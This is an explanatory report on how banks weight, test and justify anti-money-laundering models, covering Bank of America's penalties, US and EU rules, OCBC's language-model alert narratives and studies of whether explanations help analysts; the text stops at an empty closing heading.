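A bank's "exposure" can mean the risk that criminals launder money through it or the risk that a regulator fines it. To assess the laundering risk, the Dutch Banking Association recommends starting with the inherent risk, the likelihood and impact of each kind of laundering before any controls. The bank then works out how far its controls reduce that risk. It compares what is left, the residual risk, with its risk appetite, the amount of risk it has decided to accept.

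The invented figures below compare structuring with trade-based laundering, in which criminals move value by trading goods, for example by buying cars with drug money and exporting them.

| | Cash structuring | Trade-based laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes a year | 40 | 4 |
| Average amount | €50,000 | €2 million |
| Inherent exposure | €2 million | €8 million |
| Share of schemes the controls catch | 90% | 25% |
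| Residual exposure | €200,000 | €6 million |

The controls miss four structuring schemes and three trade-based ones, so the two risks look similar by number of missed cases. But the residual trade-based risk is 30 times as large by value. Banks rarely know such numbers and often have to use ratings such as low, medium and high instead. Money is also a crude measure of impact, because a small transfer can pay for a terrorist attack.

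A bank's exposure to penalties depends on whether a regulator finds a failure, how serious the regulator considers it, and what the bank knew. US banks must report transactions of at least $5,000 if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the money is criminal, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) explains that a violation counts as wilful in a civil case if the bank showed reckless disregard or wilful blindness. A bank that tests its thresholds and then ignores bad results therefore increases its exposure.

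Fear of penalties can lead to defensive reporting, in which a bank files a SAR to protect itself and not because it suspects anything. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a bank might file a SAR on every deposit of $9,500. That would lower its exposure to penalties but not the risk of laundering, because a report on a baker's ordinary weekend takings doesn't help the police. According to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering*, FinCEN has confirmed that a transaction near the threshold does not automatically require a SAR. The bank still has to assess whether the customer meant to avoid the cash report. If the bank uses SARs as labels, defensive reporting can also distort the model, which learns to give weight to whatever staff were afraid not to report.

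Laundering risk built up at Bank of America for years before any large penalty followed. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against the bank, partly over how its monitoring system weighted risk factors. The system gave points to alerts, grouped them by customer and opened a case once a group reached 20 points within 13 months, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026). Internal tests repeatedly showed that some high-risk factors carried only one point, so a customer with nothing else on record would have needed 20 of them to trigger a case. Of the groups just below 20 points, between 38% and 45% warranted a suspicious activity report (SAR).

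Managers knew about the problem long before they fixed it. By April 2020 at the latest, analyses at the bank's brokerage arm had shown reportable cases below the threshold, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. In 2023 the bank's head of financial crimes had an unfavourable test repeated, and the second test concluded that the system was working as intended. The bank lowered the threshold that December. A review of earlier activity then found nearly 8,900 missed SARs covering almost $4 billion.

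The delay probably saved the bank hundreds of millions of dollars, because it expected to need about 750 more staff once it lowered the threshold. If it had judged its weights only by the penalties they attracted, it might have seen little wrong with them until December 2024, when its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued a cease-and-desist order. A bank should therefore compare its model with the laundering risks and consider penalties separately.

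### Linking features to risks

Before a bank can check how much weight its model gives to a risk, it has to decide which features indicate that risk. The Dutch Banking Association recommends that the bank first list each risk's manifestations, meaning the ways it shows up in a customer's characteristics or transactions. Structuring has only a few manifestations, while VAT carousel fraud, in which companies trade goods across borders in a circle and one of them disappears with the tax, has many.

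A small part of such a map might look like this:

| Risk | Manifestation | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cash structuring | Repeated deposits just under a limit | Deposits of €8,000 to €10,000 this month |
| Cash structuring | Deposits spread over several places | Branches used for cash this week |
| Trade-based laundering | Payments abroad that do not fit the business | Transfers to high-risk countries |
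| Trade-based laundering | Invoices that do not match the goods | None |
| Terrorist financing | Small payments towards a conflict area | Transfers to high-risk countries |

The empty cell is the most useful entry because it shows that the bank needs another control for false invoices. The model never receives the invoices, so no choice of weights can make it respond to false ones.

Bank of America's map would have had a gap for money orders, which are prepaid slips that work like cheques. Its system did only limited monitoring of money order deposits and did not distinguish them from similar instruments. Between October 2020 and May 2025, two online car auction firms received more than 680,000 money orders that formed about 220,000 suspicious groups. The orders in each group were often in sequence and for round amounts, and added up to just under $3,000, the threshold at which identification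 rules apply. The pattern matched a known scheme in which criminals buy vehicles and export them. A reviewer who looked only at the weights of existing features would not have noticed that a feature for money orders was missing.

Analysts and compliance staff should both help draw up the map, because analysts know what they look for during an investigation and compliance staff know which risks the bank has to cover. They should finish it before they see the model's weights. Otherwise they may be tempted to assign an influential feature to whichever risk looks neglected.

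Some features belong to several risks, as transfers to high-risk countries do in the table. Counting a shared feature's whole contribution under each risk makes the totals too large, and splitting it equally is arbitrary. The bank can give a range instead. If trade-based laundering's own features contribute 2 and its shared features contribute 10, its total lies between 2 and 12.

For a triage model, the map must also include the rules that raise the alerts, because the model cannot catch anything that no rule flagged.

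### Features, alerts and SARs per risk

The Dutch Banking Association proposes measuring how well a model covers each risk by counting the features, alerts and SARs linked to that risk.

Counting features shows whether the model could detect the risk. This is especially useful for rare risks, which produce too few alerts to judge by results. The association also recommends checking how strongly each feature correlates with the score, assuming that the score only rises or only falls as the feature increases. The model is unlikely to cover a risk well if the risk has few features or if those features correlate weakly with the score.

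That check works badly for rare features, such as the court order described earlier. In the additive example model, a court order adds 3 to the log-odds and a new account adds 0.6, yet the court order's correlation with the score would be 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the new account. The association itself points out that rare features can matter greatly in individual cases. The count also has a weakness, because ten versions of the same cash total cover no more of a risk than one does.

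Alerts per risk is a measure of what the model actually responds to. Data scientists calculate each feature's contribution to each alert, for example with Shapley values, and add up the contributions linked to the same risk. They then divide the total by the cut-off score. If the contributions linked to cash structuring total 24 over all alerts and the cut-off is 0.8, the result is

24 / 0.8 = 30

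so about 30 alerts belong to that risk. The reasoning is that it takes a score of 0.8 to produce an alert, so 24 points of score are enough for 30 alerts.

The 30 alerts may not be specific alerts that an investigator could pick out. Structuring might have contributed 0.8 to each of 30 alerts and nothing to the rest, or 0.24 to each of 100 alerts without being the main reason for any of them. It might also have contributed a total of +34 in some alerts and −10 in others. The bank should therefore also count the alerts in which structuring made the largest contribution.

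The results for all risks may not add up to the number of alerts either. Suppose the model raised 100 alerts with an average score of 0.9, and the baseline is 0.02. The contributions total 100 × (0.9 − 0.02) = 88, which the formula turns into 110 alerts. Dividing structuring's contribution of 24 by the total of 88 instead attributes about 27 of the 100 alerts to structuring.

This error is small at a cut-off of 0.8 but serious at the low cut-offs of a triage model. With a cut-off of 0.05, an alert that scores 0.60 would count as nearly 12 alerts. For a triage model, it is better to count each alert once and divide it among the risks in proportion to their positive contributions. If structuring contributed +0.3 and the other risks together +0.5, structuring would receive three-eighths of the alert.

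SARs per risk is the same calculation, restricted to alerts that led to a SAR. If the structuring contributions in those alerts total 8, the model's alerts led to about 10 structuring SARs. Investigators can also record the risk when they file the report, which is more informative because it shows what they suspected, not just what affected the score. If they recorded only four of those ten SARs as structuring, the model may have flagged customers who warranted a report, but for the wrong reasons.

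Many SARs for a risk are good evidence of coverage if the model's overall recall and precision are high, though only for the manifestations that its features describe. A low number means little without the other two measures, as this invented example shows:

| Risk | Features | Alerts | SARs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash structuring | 9 | 30 | 10 |
| Trade-based laundering | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Terrorist financing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

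The model evidently responds to signs of trade-based laundering, but analysts report no cases of it. Either the alerts are false or the analysts do not recognise the scheme. The bank also cannot conclude that terrorist financing is rare, because a model with only one relevant feature would probably miss it.

### Sampling below the line

All three measures describe what the model responds to, not what it misses. To find what it misses, the bank needs below-the-line sampling, the review of closed alerts described earlier. The bank can sample at random to estimate the overall miss rate, or target a particular risk.

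Checking how a filter handles rare risks requires targeted samples. If a filter closes 6,000 alerts a year and 60 of them came from rules on trade-based laundering, a random sample of 300 would contain three of those 60 on average. Reviewing all 60 would take a fifth of the work and reveal far more about that risk. The bank should select these alerts by the rule that raised them, because the model's contributions may be wrong.

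Each missed case then has to be classified by the risk it involves. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, the model missed 5 of the 100 that deserved investigation. Suppose four of the 100 concerned trade-based laundering, and three of those were among the five missed. Overall recall is still 95%, but recall is 25% for trade-based laundering and 98% for everything else. Four cases are too few for a reliable percentage, but they are enough to justify a larger targeted sample.

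The Dutch Banking Association insists that people make this assignment, because the score of a missed alert is too low for its explanation to reflect the behaviour. Suppose a car dealer with a new account and regular tax payments launders money through false invoices. The dealer has no unusual cash or transfers to high-risk countries, so the additive model explains the score as follows:

- unusual cash: −0.36
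- high-risk country: −0.18
- new account: +0.45
- regular tax payments: −0.40

The alert scores 1.5%, and the filter closes it. Only the new account raises the score, so an automatic assignment would put the case under whatever risk that feature belongs to. The false invoices cannot appear in the explanation because the model had no data on them.

Ideally, two analysts separately assign each missed case to a risk, without seeing the score or the contributions. They should be able to choose more than one risk, or none on the list. If several cases fit none of the listed risks, they may point to a new kind of laundering, which the bank should then add to its risk assessment and cover with a rule or a model.

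The bank also needs to decide in advance how many misses it will tolerate for each risk. Bank of America had no objective tolerance for most of the period in question. When it recalibrated its system in 2021, it described the goal as reducing the caseload with a "permissible" loss of SARs.

### Tests built from official patterns

Reviewers could also compare the model's alerts with official descriptions of laundering. If most of the alerts fit a pattern that the authorities have published, the model's criteria seem to agree with the regulator's. But this test can be worthless if the data was generated from the same patterns.

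*AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,090,173 transactions by Australian customers, of which about 0.16% were laundering. The program gave customers normal spending habits, then made some of them launder money using methods based on guidance from AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency. To simulate structuring, for instance, it split a sum into several payments, mostly just below A$10,000. A detector trained on these data found 97% of the laundering in the test portion, and 84% of what it flagged was laundering.

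All the laundering the detector caught fits a pattern derived from AUSTRAC because the data contain no other kind, so the 100% result was certain before training began. A detector that caught a single laundering transaction and missed the rest would also have scored 100%. The program that generates the data also adjusts its settings and runs again until several detection-rate measures meet their targets.

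Huda and colleagues built the simulation because real bank data are confidential, and it is a reasonable way to compare detection methods. It can't show whether a model would detect laundering that the authorities have not yet described. By the researchers' own measure, the data cover 75% of AUSTRAC's rules, so the detector has presumably not been tested on the rest.

A more demanding test measures the share of official patterns that the model detects, rather than the share of its detections that fit a pattern. Data scientists can also leave one pattern, such as long chains of transfers, out of the training data and check whether the model still finds it. A bank that writes test alerts from the same list of warning signs as its monitoring rules should take the same precautions.

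### US rules

US banks have a legal duty to control money-laundering risks, but there is currently no enforceable federal standard for the models they use to do it. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued new guidance on model risk, the harm that a wrong or misused model can cause. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance replaces both SR 11-7, the general guidance of 2011, and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance.

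The new guidance contains principles for testing, validating and overseeing models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that these are not enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from them. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It does not cover fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, generative AI, or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

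The guidance therefore covers a boosted-tree triage model, but not the fixed rules that raise its alerts or a language model that reads them, even when a bank uses all three in sequence.

The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap in November with a framework for examiners reviewing generative and agentic systems, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". The April guidance still applies to other AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the framework as adding no new requirements, though it lists transaction monitoring among the uses that raise compliance questions. Examiners may also ask whether human oversight is real, and an employee who approves hundreds of alert closures an hour would be unlikely to satisfy them.

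The agencies also promised to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. That request was still a plan in June 2026, according to CNA, and does not appear to have come out by early December. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request about technology examinations, although it mentions AI agents.

The underlying duty may also change. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks' anti-money-laundering programmes by their effectiveness instead of their technical compliance. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures to carry it out. Banks would have to assess their risks, update that assessment when the risks change significantly, and devote more attention to higher-risk customers and activities. According to Mondaq, they would also have to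 consider FinCEN's national priorities "as appropriate" and could explicitly give less priority to lower risks. Under the proposal, examiners and auditors should not substitute their own subjective judgement for a bank's reasonable one.

This proposal is not yet law. Comments closed on 9 June, and the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules for its banks in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described all the agencies' rules as proposals.

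If FinCEN adopts its rule in this form, a bank will find it easier to defend giving a minor risk a low weight, provided its risk assessment supports that weight. This tolerance is unlikely to extend to missed reports. FinCEN based its case against Bank of America on the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, so a bank cannot excuse missed reports by arguing that there is no enforceable standard for models.

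### EU rules

From 10 July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will apply directly to banks in every member state. Article 10 requires each bank to assess the risks of its whole business, taking into account the EU's and its own country's risk assessments. Banks will have to report suspicious transactions of any amount, whereas the US reporting duty starts at $5,000. A model that gives heavy weight to large sums may therefore fit the US reporting rule better than the EU one.

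Article 76 of the regulation allows automated decisions, including those that involve AI, but attaches conditions. According to the Dutch Banking Association, a person must meaningfully review decisions such as refusing a customer, blocking a transaction or changing the level of checks on a customer.

The association's examples do not include closing an alert. A bank could argue that a closure changes nothing for the customer and so needs no individual review. A supervisor could reply that each closure is a decision not to investigate, and that a mistaken one may leave a suspicious transaction unreported. Until there is guidance or a court ruling on this, a bank that closes alerts automatically should at least have reviewers check a sample of the closed alerts and give them the power to reopen any of them.

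The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The association reads it as currently leaving anti-money-laundering systems out of the high-risk category, which exempts them from the strictest requirements. The association represents banks that benefit from this exemption, but it adds that many of them already meet some of the Act's requirements, such as human oversight, because data protection law has similar ones.

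Data protection law also limits which criteria a bank can use. A criterion may match an official risk and still lead to unfair treatment of some customers. For example, giving weight to foreign transfers may reflect a laundering risk but also produce more alerts on migrants who send money to their families. The association suggests comparing each group's share of alerts with its share of customers, and false positive rates between groups. To make these comparisons, the bank usually needs to know which group each customer belongs to. The new regulation allows banks to process sensitive data where anti-money-laundering work requires it, with safeguards that include a ban on discriminatory decisions.

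### When a national priority conflicts with expert judgement

The two standards can conflict. Suppose the authorities make trade-based laundering through used cars a national priority. A bank gets 60 alerts a year that show signs of it. The triage model closes 54 of them, and the analysts who read the other six file one SAR. The investigators' panel gives these signs about as little weight as the model does, so the model passes every test of agreement with the experts.

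There are serious arguments for leaving the weight low. National priorities are set for the whole country, and this bank may have few car dealers among its customers. Its investigators know those customers better than the authorities do. FinCEN's proposal also supports a low weight, since it would let banks give less priority to lower risks and would defer to their reasonable judgement. Every exception also takes investigators' time. At three hours each, the 54 closed alerts would take 162 hours to investigate, and doing the same for ten such priorities would take one investigator about a year.

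On the opposing view, the single SAR may show that the scheme is rare, but it could equally result from a filter that closes nine in ten of the alerts. The low weight the investigators assigned is not independent evidence, because they have seen hardly any cases either. The bank pays for the investigations, while the harm of a missed scheme falls mostly on other people. The duty to report a suspicious transaction also has no exception for risks that are rare at a particular bank.

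A full investigation of the 54 closed alerts would settle much of this. If five of them warranted a SAR, the rate would be 9%, nearly twice the 5% threshold below which the filter closes alerts, and the low weight would be a mistake by the bank's own standard. If none did, the experts' view would have real support, because a true rate of 5% would leave none among 54 alerts only about 6% of the time.

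Until the results are available, the head of compliance should make the decision, within the risk appetite that the board has set. Investigators are the best judges of how the scheme would look in practice, but not of whether ignoring it is an acceptable risk for the bank. Data scientists can estimate how many extra alerts each option would produce. The managers responsible for the customers concerned should not have a veto. At Bank of America, compliance staff recommended closing one of the car auction firms' accounts in 2022 after more than 100 money-laundering cases. The relationship team objected that this was a large and valued client, and the bank adopted a milder plan.

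The model can keep its low weight if the head of compliance adds a rule that sends every alert with these signs to an analyst, whatever its score. The bank as a whole then covers the risk. This is simpler than raising the weight, because with one SAR to learn from, any new weight would be a guess and might distort the scores of unrelated alerts.

Analysts should investigate each of the 60 alerts and file a SAR only on those they cannot reasonably explain. Filing on all 60 might seem the safest way for the bank to avoid penalties, because the authorities have named the scheme as a priority. But if only six deserved a SAR, the other 54 would give the police more to read and make the bank's labels less accurate. The head of compliance should record the reasons for the rule and set a date to review it, for example after a year, when the bank will have 60 properly investigated cases instead of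 six.

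## Justifying the weights in a single case

An auditor may ask why the bank closed one alert, and an investigator may have to turn another into a SAR. Overall feature importances can't explain a single decision, because a feature that hardly matters on average may have decided the case. The bank needs a short written justification specific to the alert.

### What to write down

A complete justification states the facts of the alert, the features that moved the score and by how much, why each one matters for this customer, what spoke against escalation, and what would have changed the result. Suppose the running example, the alert with unusual cash and transfers to a high-risk country, belongs to a furniture shop. Under the additive model, an analyst could write:

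> The model escalated this alert because it scored 6.3%, above the threshold of 5%. The average alert scores 2.4%. The furniture shop deposited €31,000 in cash this week, compared with its usual €4,000, and sent €18,000 to a company in a high-risk country. In log-odds, the cash raised the score by 0.84 and the transfer by 0.72. Furniture buyers mostly pay by card, so this much cash is hard to explain, and the shop's file lists only Dutch and German suppliers. The shop's regular tax payments (−0.40) and the account's age of six years (−0.15) lowered the score. The model would have closed the alert if the cash deposits had been normal (2.0%) or if the shop had not made the transfer (2.7%).

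Specific figures let an investigator check a claim against the account's transactions. Nahimana and Gaba (2026) argue in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* that a bank must be able to defend an alert by pointing to observable behaviour. In their example, an account's transaction rate rises sixfold within an hour, and the money then goes to seven new recipients within 30 minutes. "Velocity: +0.9" might describe the same event, but it would be useless in a suspicious activity report (SAR).

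The remarks about card payments and suppliers come from the analyst, who read the customer file. The model received four yes-or-no features and had no data on suppliers. The bank should label such remarks as the analyst's own, or readers will credit the model with reasons it never used.

The café owner in Utrecht who deposited €10,500 might get this justification:

> The model closed this alert without review. The café had deposited €10,500 in cash, and the model scored the alert at 2.7%, below the 5% threshold. The unusual cash raised the score by 0.84. Regular tax payments (−0.40), the absence of transfers to high-risk countries (−0.18) and the age of the account (−0.15) lowered it. Either a transfer to a high-risk country (6.3%) or the lack of a tax record (5.7%) would have raised the score enough to send the alert to an analyst.

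The justification lacks an explanation of what the cash means for this café, which nobody can give because nobody opened the café's file. Its last two sentences are still useful to a reviewer because they show that the alert would have stayed open without the tax record. But investigators may not accept the tax record as a reason to close the alert, since a launderer who passes criminal cash off as café takings would pay tax on it too.

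A justification should give the score itself rather than a label such as "confident". Shahbazi and colleagues used conformal prediction, a method that attaches labels to cases at a chosen error rate, on about 1.24 million simulated payments. With a target of 90%, their best network unambiguously labelled nearly 15% of the payments, about 180,000, as laundering. Only 2,094 were laundering, so roughly 99 in 100 of these labels were wrong. The method still worked as designed, because its guarantee concerns recall, not precision.

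### Faithful and plausible explanations

If an auditor asks about the café a year later, an analyst might look into it and reply that there was a street festival that weekend. The festival is a good reason to close the alert, but the model had no data on festivals. The analyst's explanation is plausible, meaning it sounds right to the reader, but it isn't faithful, because it doesn't report what drove the decision.

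Explanations can also be faithful but implausible. Most investigators would consider "The score is low because the customer is a small import firm" a poor reason, but it would alert the bank to the distorted labels described earlier. A bank that grades explanations by how convincing its staff find them would give a low grade to the explanation it most needs to see.

An explanation's "faithfulness" can mean how well it matches the model's reasons or how well it matches the true laundering scheme. Shahbazi and colleagues use the second meaning, so an explanation can score low even when it reports the network's reasons correctly. A bank that buys a product with a high faithfulness score should therefore ask which of the two the vendor measured.

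*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), warns that no universally accepted measure exists of whether an explanation is correct or complete. It adds that SHAP and similar methods may misrepresent the model's actual decision, and that a misleading explanation can look plausible. The practical test is to change the fact the explanation names and see whether the score changes, as Uddin and Aziz did when they removed the top-ranked features.

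### Ten features out of 280

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes the money-mule detection system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. A boosted-tree model scores each customer on 280 features, and TreeSHAP calculates how much each feature contributed to the score. The software selects the ten largest contributions by absolute value. A language model on the bank's own hardware then uses them to write a short account of red flags, with reasons and supporting features for each. It receives each feature's contribution, meaning and value, along with the median and 90th percentile for comparison. Its instructions allow it to cite only these ten features.

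After OCBC introduced the system, its three analysts confirmed 89% of alerts as mules, up from 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month. The scoring model presumably accounts for most of the improvement, since OCBC did not compare analysts with and without the narratives. The language model's instructions also call only for suspicious patterns, so analysts read the case against the customer before deciding whether to confirm the alert, which may have raised the confirmation rate.

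To choose a language model, OCBC had evaluators rate narratives for 20 alerts from 1 to 5, without knowing which of three models had written them. The winner, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 4.20 for factual accuracy but 2.90 for completeness. Common errors across the three models included invented or exaggerated SHAP values, some of them ten times too large, and misread ratios of incoming to outgoing money. Because all 20 alerts concerned confirmed money mules, the test could not show how damning a narrative about an innocent customer would sound.

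One of the published narratives mistakenly describes an "entity" that has existed for over 32 years and suggests that someone may be misusing established accounts. The mistake most likely comes from a feature that counts the days since the customer's birth, which would mean the customer was 32 years old. The analyst confirmed the alert, and the mistake may have made no difference. But the customer's age is the model's most important feature overall, and a reviewer reading this narrative would not learn that age had raised the score.

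The OCBC team contradicts itself by reporting that low activity pushed scores down and then concluding that inactive accounts are the stronger sign of a mule. A justification should state in words whether each feature raised or lowered the risk, because even specialists confuse the two.

Leaving out the other 270 features can hide more than such slips. Across 400 customers, the 15 most important features accounted for about 46% of the total size of the contributions, and the remaining 265 accounted for more than half. The ten features chosen for a particular customer may account for more or less than 46%, and the narrative does not include the figure.

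Suppose a customer's baseline is −1.0 in log-odds. The ten listed features add 1.5 and the other 270 add 1.2, so the score is 1.7, or about 85%. OCBC's threshold is 80%, or log-odds of 1.39. With the listed features alone, the customer would have scored 0.5, or 62%, and there would have been no alert. The narrative could therefore be true in every statement and still not explain why the customer was above the threshold.

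That 1.2 could be a single signal spread thinly over many features, as in the earlier cash example. This is likely at OCBC, where 263 of the 280 features describe transactions and the bank calculates them over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. The omitted features might also include many small signs of innocence, or a sensitive feature such as the customer's country of domicile, which a reviewer would want to see even if its contribution were small.

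The bank can fix much of this by grouping related features before it selects the top ten and adding a line for the total of everything else. If the listed items alone do not bring the score over the threshold, the software should keep adding items until they do.

### Language models that decide for themselves

At OCBC, the language model only describes a score that another model has calculated. In other systems, the language model decides what to do with the alert. Such a model has billions of parameters and no readable list of weights. It can generate reasons for its decision, but it does so in the same way as it generates any other text, and they may not match what produced the decision.

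*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* describes a system that tries to tie the reasons to the decision:

1. Software puts the usual contents of an alert and similar past cases into a small bundle of evidence, in which every item has an identifier.
2. The language model chooses to dismiss, monitor or escalate the alert. It must cite an item for each claim and list contradicting or missing evidence separately.
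3. A program rejects citations of items that do not exist, as well as amounts and dates that do not match the evidence, and asks the model for a corrected version.
4. The system then runs counterfactual checks. It makes small changes that should reverse the decision, such as removing the signs of structuring, or takes away an item the model relied on, and runs the alert again.

The researchers tested the system on artificial data. The main dataset has over 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated from a statistical model of real data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank. A simulator called AMLSim supplied further transactions with known laundering schemes. The researchers also created the policy documents and case notes that the system retrieved. They trained on the earliest 70% of alerts, used the next 10% for tuning and tested on the latest 20%.

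| Method | PR-AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Citation validity | Evidence support | Counterfactual faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| Boosted trees | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Graph neural network | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| With retrieved evidence | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
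| With evidence and counterfactual checks | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. F1 for escalations is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high. Citation validity is the share of cited items that exist in the bundle. Evidence support is the share of sentences whose cited items contain the names and figures in the sentence. The counterfactual faithfulness test removes an important cited item and runs the alert again. The model passes if it stops citing the item and adjusts its reasoning or decision in the expected direction.

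Retrieval made the largest difference. Without it, the language model did worse than boosted trees, and more than a third of its citations referred to nothing. The counterfactual checks also helped, improving faithfulness more than detection. Even the full system failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts, slightly more than the simple rules did, although it may have marked some of them for monitoring.

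Many justifications can contain an error even when average accuracy is high. If errors were independent, a justification with eight citations would have a 15% chance of containing at least one invented citation. A justification with eight sentences would have a 64% chance of containing at least one sentence unsupported by its evidence.

The counterfactual figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the program in step 3 already rejects citations of missing items. The model therefore has little opportunity to keep citing evidence that the test has removed. The faithfulness score does not separate avoiding such citations from the harder task of adjusting the reasoning. Nobody could repeat the experiment from the paper's description, because the researchers do not name the language models they used, and the section they cite for details of the counterfactual test is not in the paper.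 They also give no error ranges.

To save money, the researchers suggest running the full process only on ambiguous or high-risk alerts. A bank that did this would have no tested justification for the alerts its model confidently dismisses, which no analyst reads.

### What a counterfactual check proves

Suppose a language model escalates the furniture shop's alert and gives the cash deposits as the reason. The bank reruns the alert with the shop's usual takings in place of those deposits, and the model still escalates. The deposits were therefore not necessary for the decision, and the model's stated reason is at best incomplete.

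If the model still escalates the alert after the bank removes the cash deposits from the file, the deposits may have influenced the original decision anyway, because the cash and the transfer abroad might each have been enough alone. To find out, the bank removes the transfer and leaves the cash in place, then removes both. If the model closes the alert only when both are gone, either one was sufficient. If it escalates even then, neither decided the case, and the bank has to look for the cause elsewhere in the file.

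Passing the check proves only that the decision depended on the changed fact in this alert. A model might escalate customers with a lot of cash only if the owner has a foreign-sounding name. Removing the cash would close the alert, so the check would pass even though the justification never mentioned the name. The bank can find such omissions only by changing things the justification leaves out, such as names, postcodes and the order of the documents. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* proposes a related test, in which irrelevant changes should leave the decision unchanged, but its results table has no result for this test.

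A reason can pass these checks and still be a bad one. For example, a model that closes alerts because the customer is a small import firm would pass every check on that fact.

If the bank deletes the deposits but leaves a line stating that a cash rule triggered the alert, the model may react to the contradiction rather than to the missing deposits. The 2026 study counted a proposed change as reversing the decision if it altered the result of a separate validator, which could be a set of rules or a simple scoring model. The full system found such a change for 58% of alerts, so that figure describes the validator at least as much as the language model.

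Language models can also answer the same question differently because they choose words partly at random, so one run before the change and one after it are not enough. If the model escalates the original alert in 14 of 20 runs and the changed one in 5 of 20, the deposits very probably affect its decision. With many designed alerts, the bank could estimate the model's weights in the same way as an investigator's in the policy-capturing study.

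### Whether explanations help analysts

The best-controlled evidence here is on card fraud and several years old. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional fraud analysts review purchases from an online retailer. The researchers selected purchases so that half were fraudulent and all had scores in the range where the retailer's model was least certain. The analysts reviewed 200 purchases with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score as well, and then 300 for each of three explanation methods (SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME), which added the six features with the largest contributions.

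*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. It used 500 purchases per condition, kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, and let analysts pass a purchase on to a senior colleague. In two extra conditions, analysts saw explanations made of randomly chosen features or of irrelevant ones, such as the last digits of an internet address.

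| Information shown | 2021: accuracy | 2021: recall | 2021: time | 2022: accuracy | 2022: recall | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 36% | 60 s | 77% | 49% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 45 s | 82% | 49% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 60% | 31% | 46 s | 82% | 38% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 43 s | 81% | 41% | 10.0% | 66 s |
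| With LIME | 59% | 27% | 50 s | 83% | 39% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| With random features | – | – | – | 83% | 39% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | – | 81% | 30% | 9.7% | 62 s |

In 2021 the score made analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to about chance. Explanations appeared to recover most of the lost accuracy, though the improvement was not statistically significant. In 2022 the score raised accuracy. Explanations had no measurable effect except to make analysts take longer, and random explanations did about as well as real ones.

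Accuracy is a poor guide when most cases are innocent, so Amarasinghe and colleagues preferred to measure the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They counted a missed fraud at three times its value and a blocked honest purchase at 0.8 times its value. A bank would need different numbers, because it doesn't lose a sale when it misses a launderer.

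The time saving needs similar care, because about 22 of the 28 seconds saved come from analysts passing fewer purchases to a senior colleague once they saw the score. The researchers added ten minutes for each purchase passed on.

The recall result is more worrying for a bank. With real explanations, analysts caught about 40% of the frauds, compared with 49% when they saw only the score. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the drop could be chance, but the explanations could also have made analysts miss more. The same three analysts went through the stages in a fixed order, so the effect of practice is hard to separate from the effect of the explanations.

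Analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, although losses were highest with LIME. This casts doubt on later evidence based on opinions. OCBC's analysts reported in 2026 that narratives made triage easier, and professionals in Na and colleagues' study rated the new kind of explanation highly, but neither result shows that decisions improved. Amarasinghe and colleagues also cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations led users to trust biased models.

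A bank can test its own analysts for over-reliance, the habit of following the model even when it is wrong. It adds alerts that the model is known to have got wrong to the queue, shows the model's explanation for a random half of them and counts how often analysts overrule the model in each half. If they correct 60 of 100 mistakes without an explanation and 45 of 100 with one, the explanation is increasing over-reliance. The queue also needs alerts that the model got right, because analysts who overruled everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

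Analysts in the 2022 experiment also wanted to know whether the highlighted features agreed with past decisions, and wanted the software to highlight the relevant data on screen so they did not have to search for it.

### What supervisors accept

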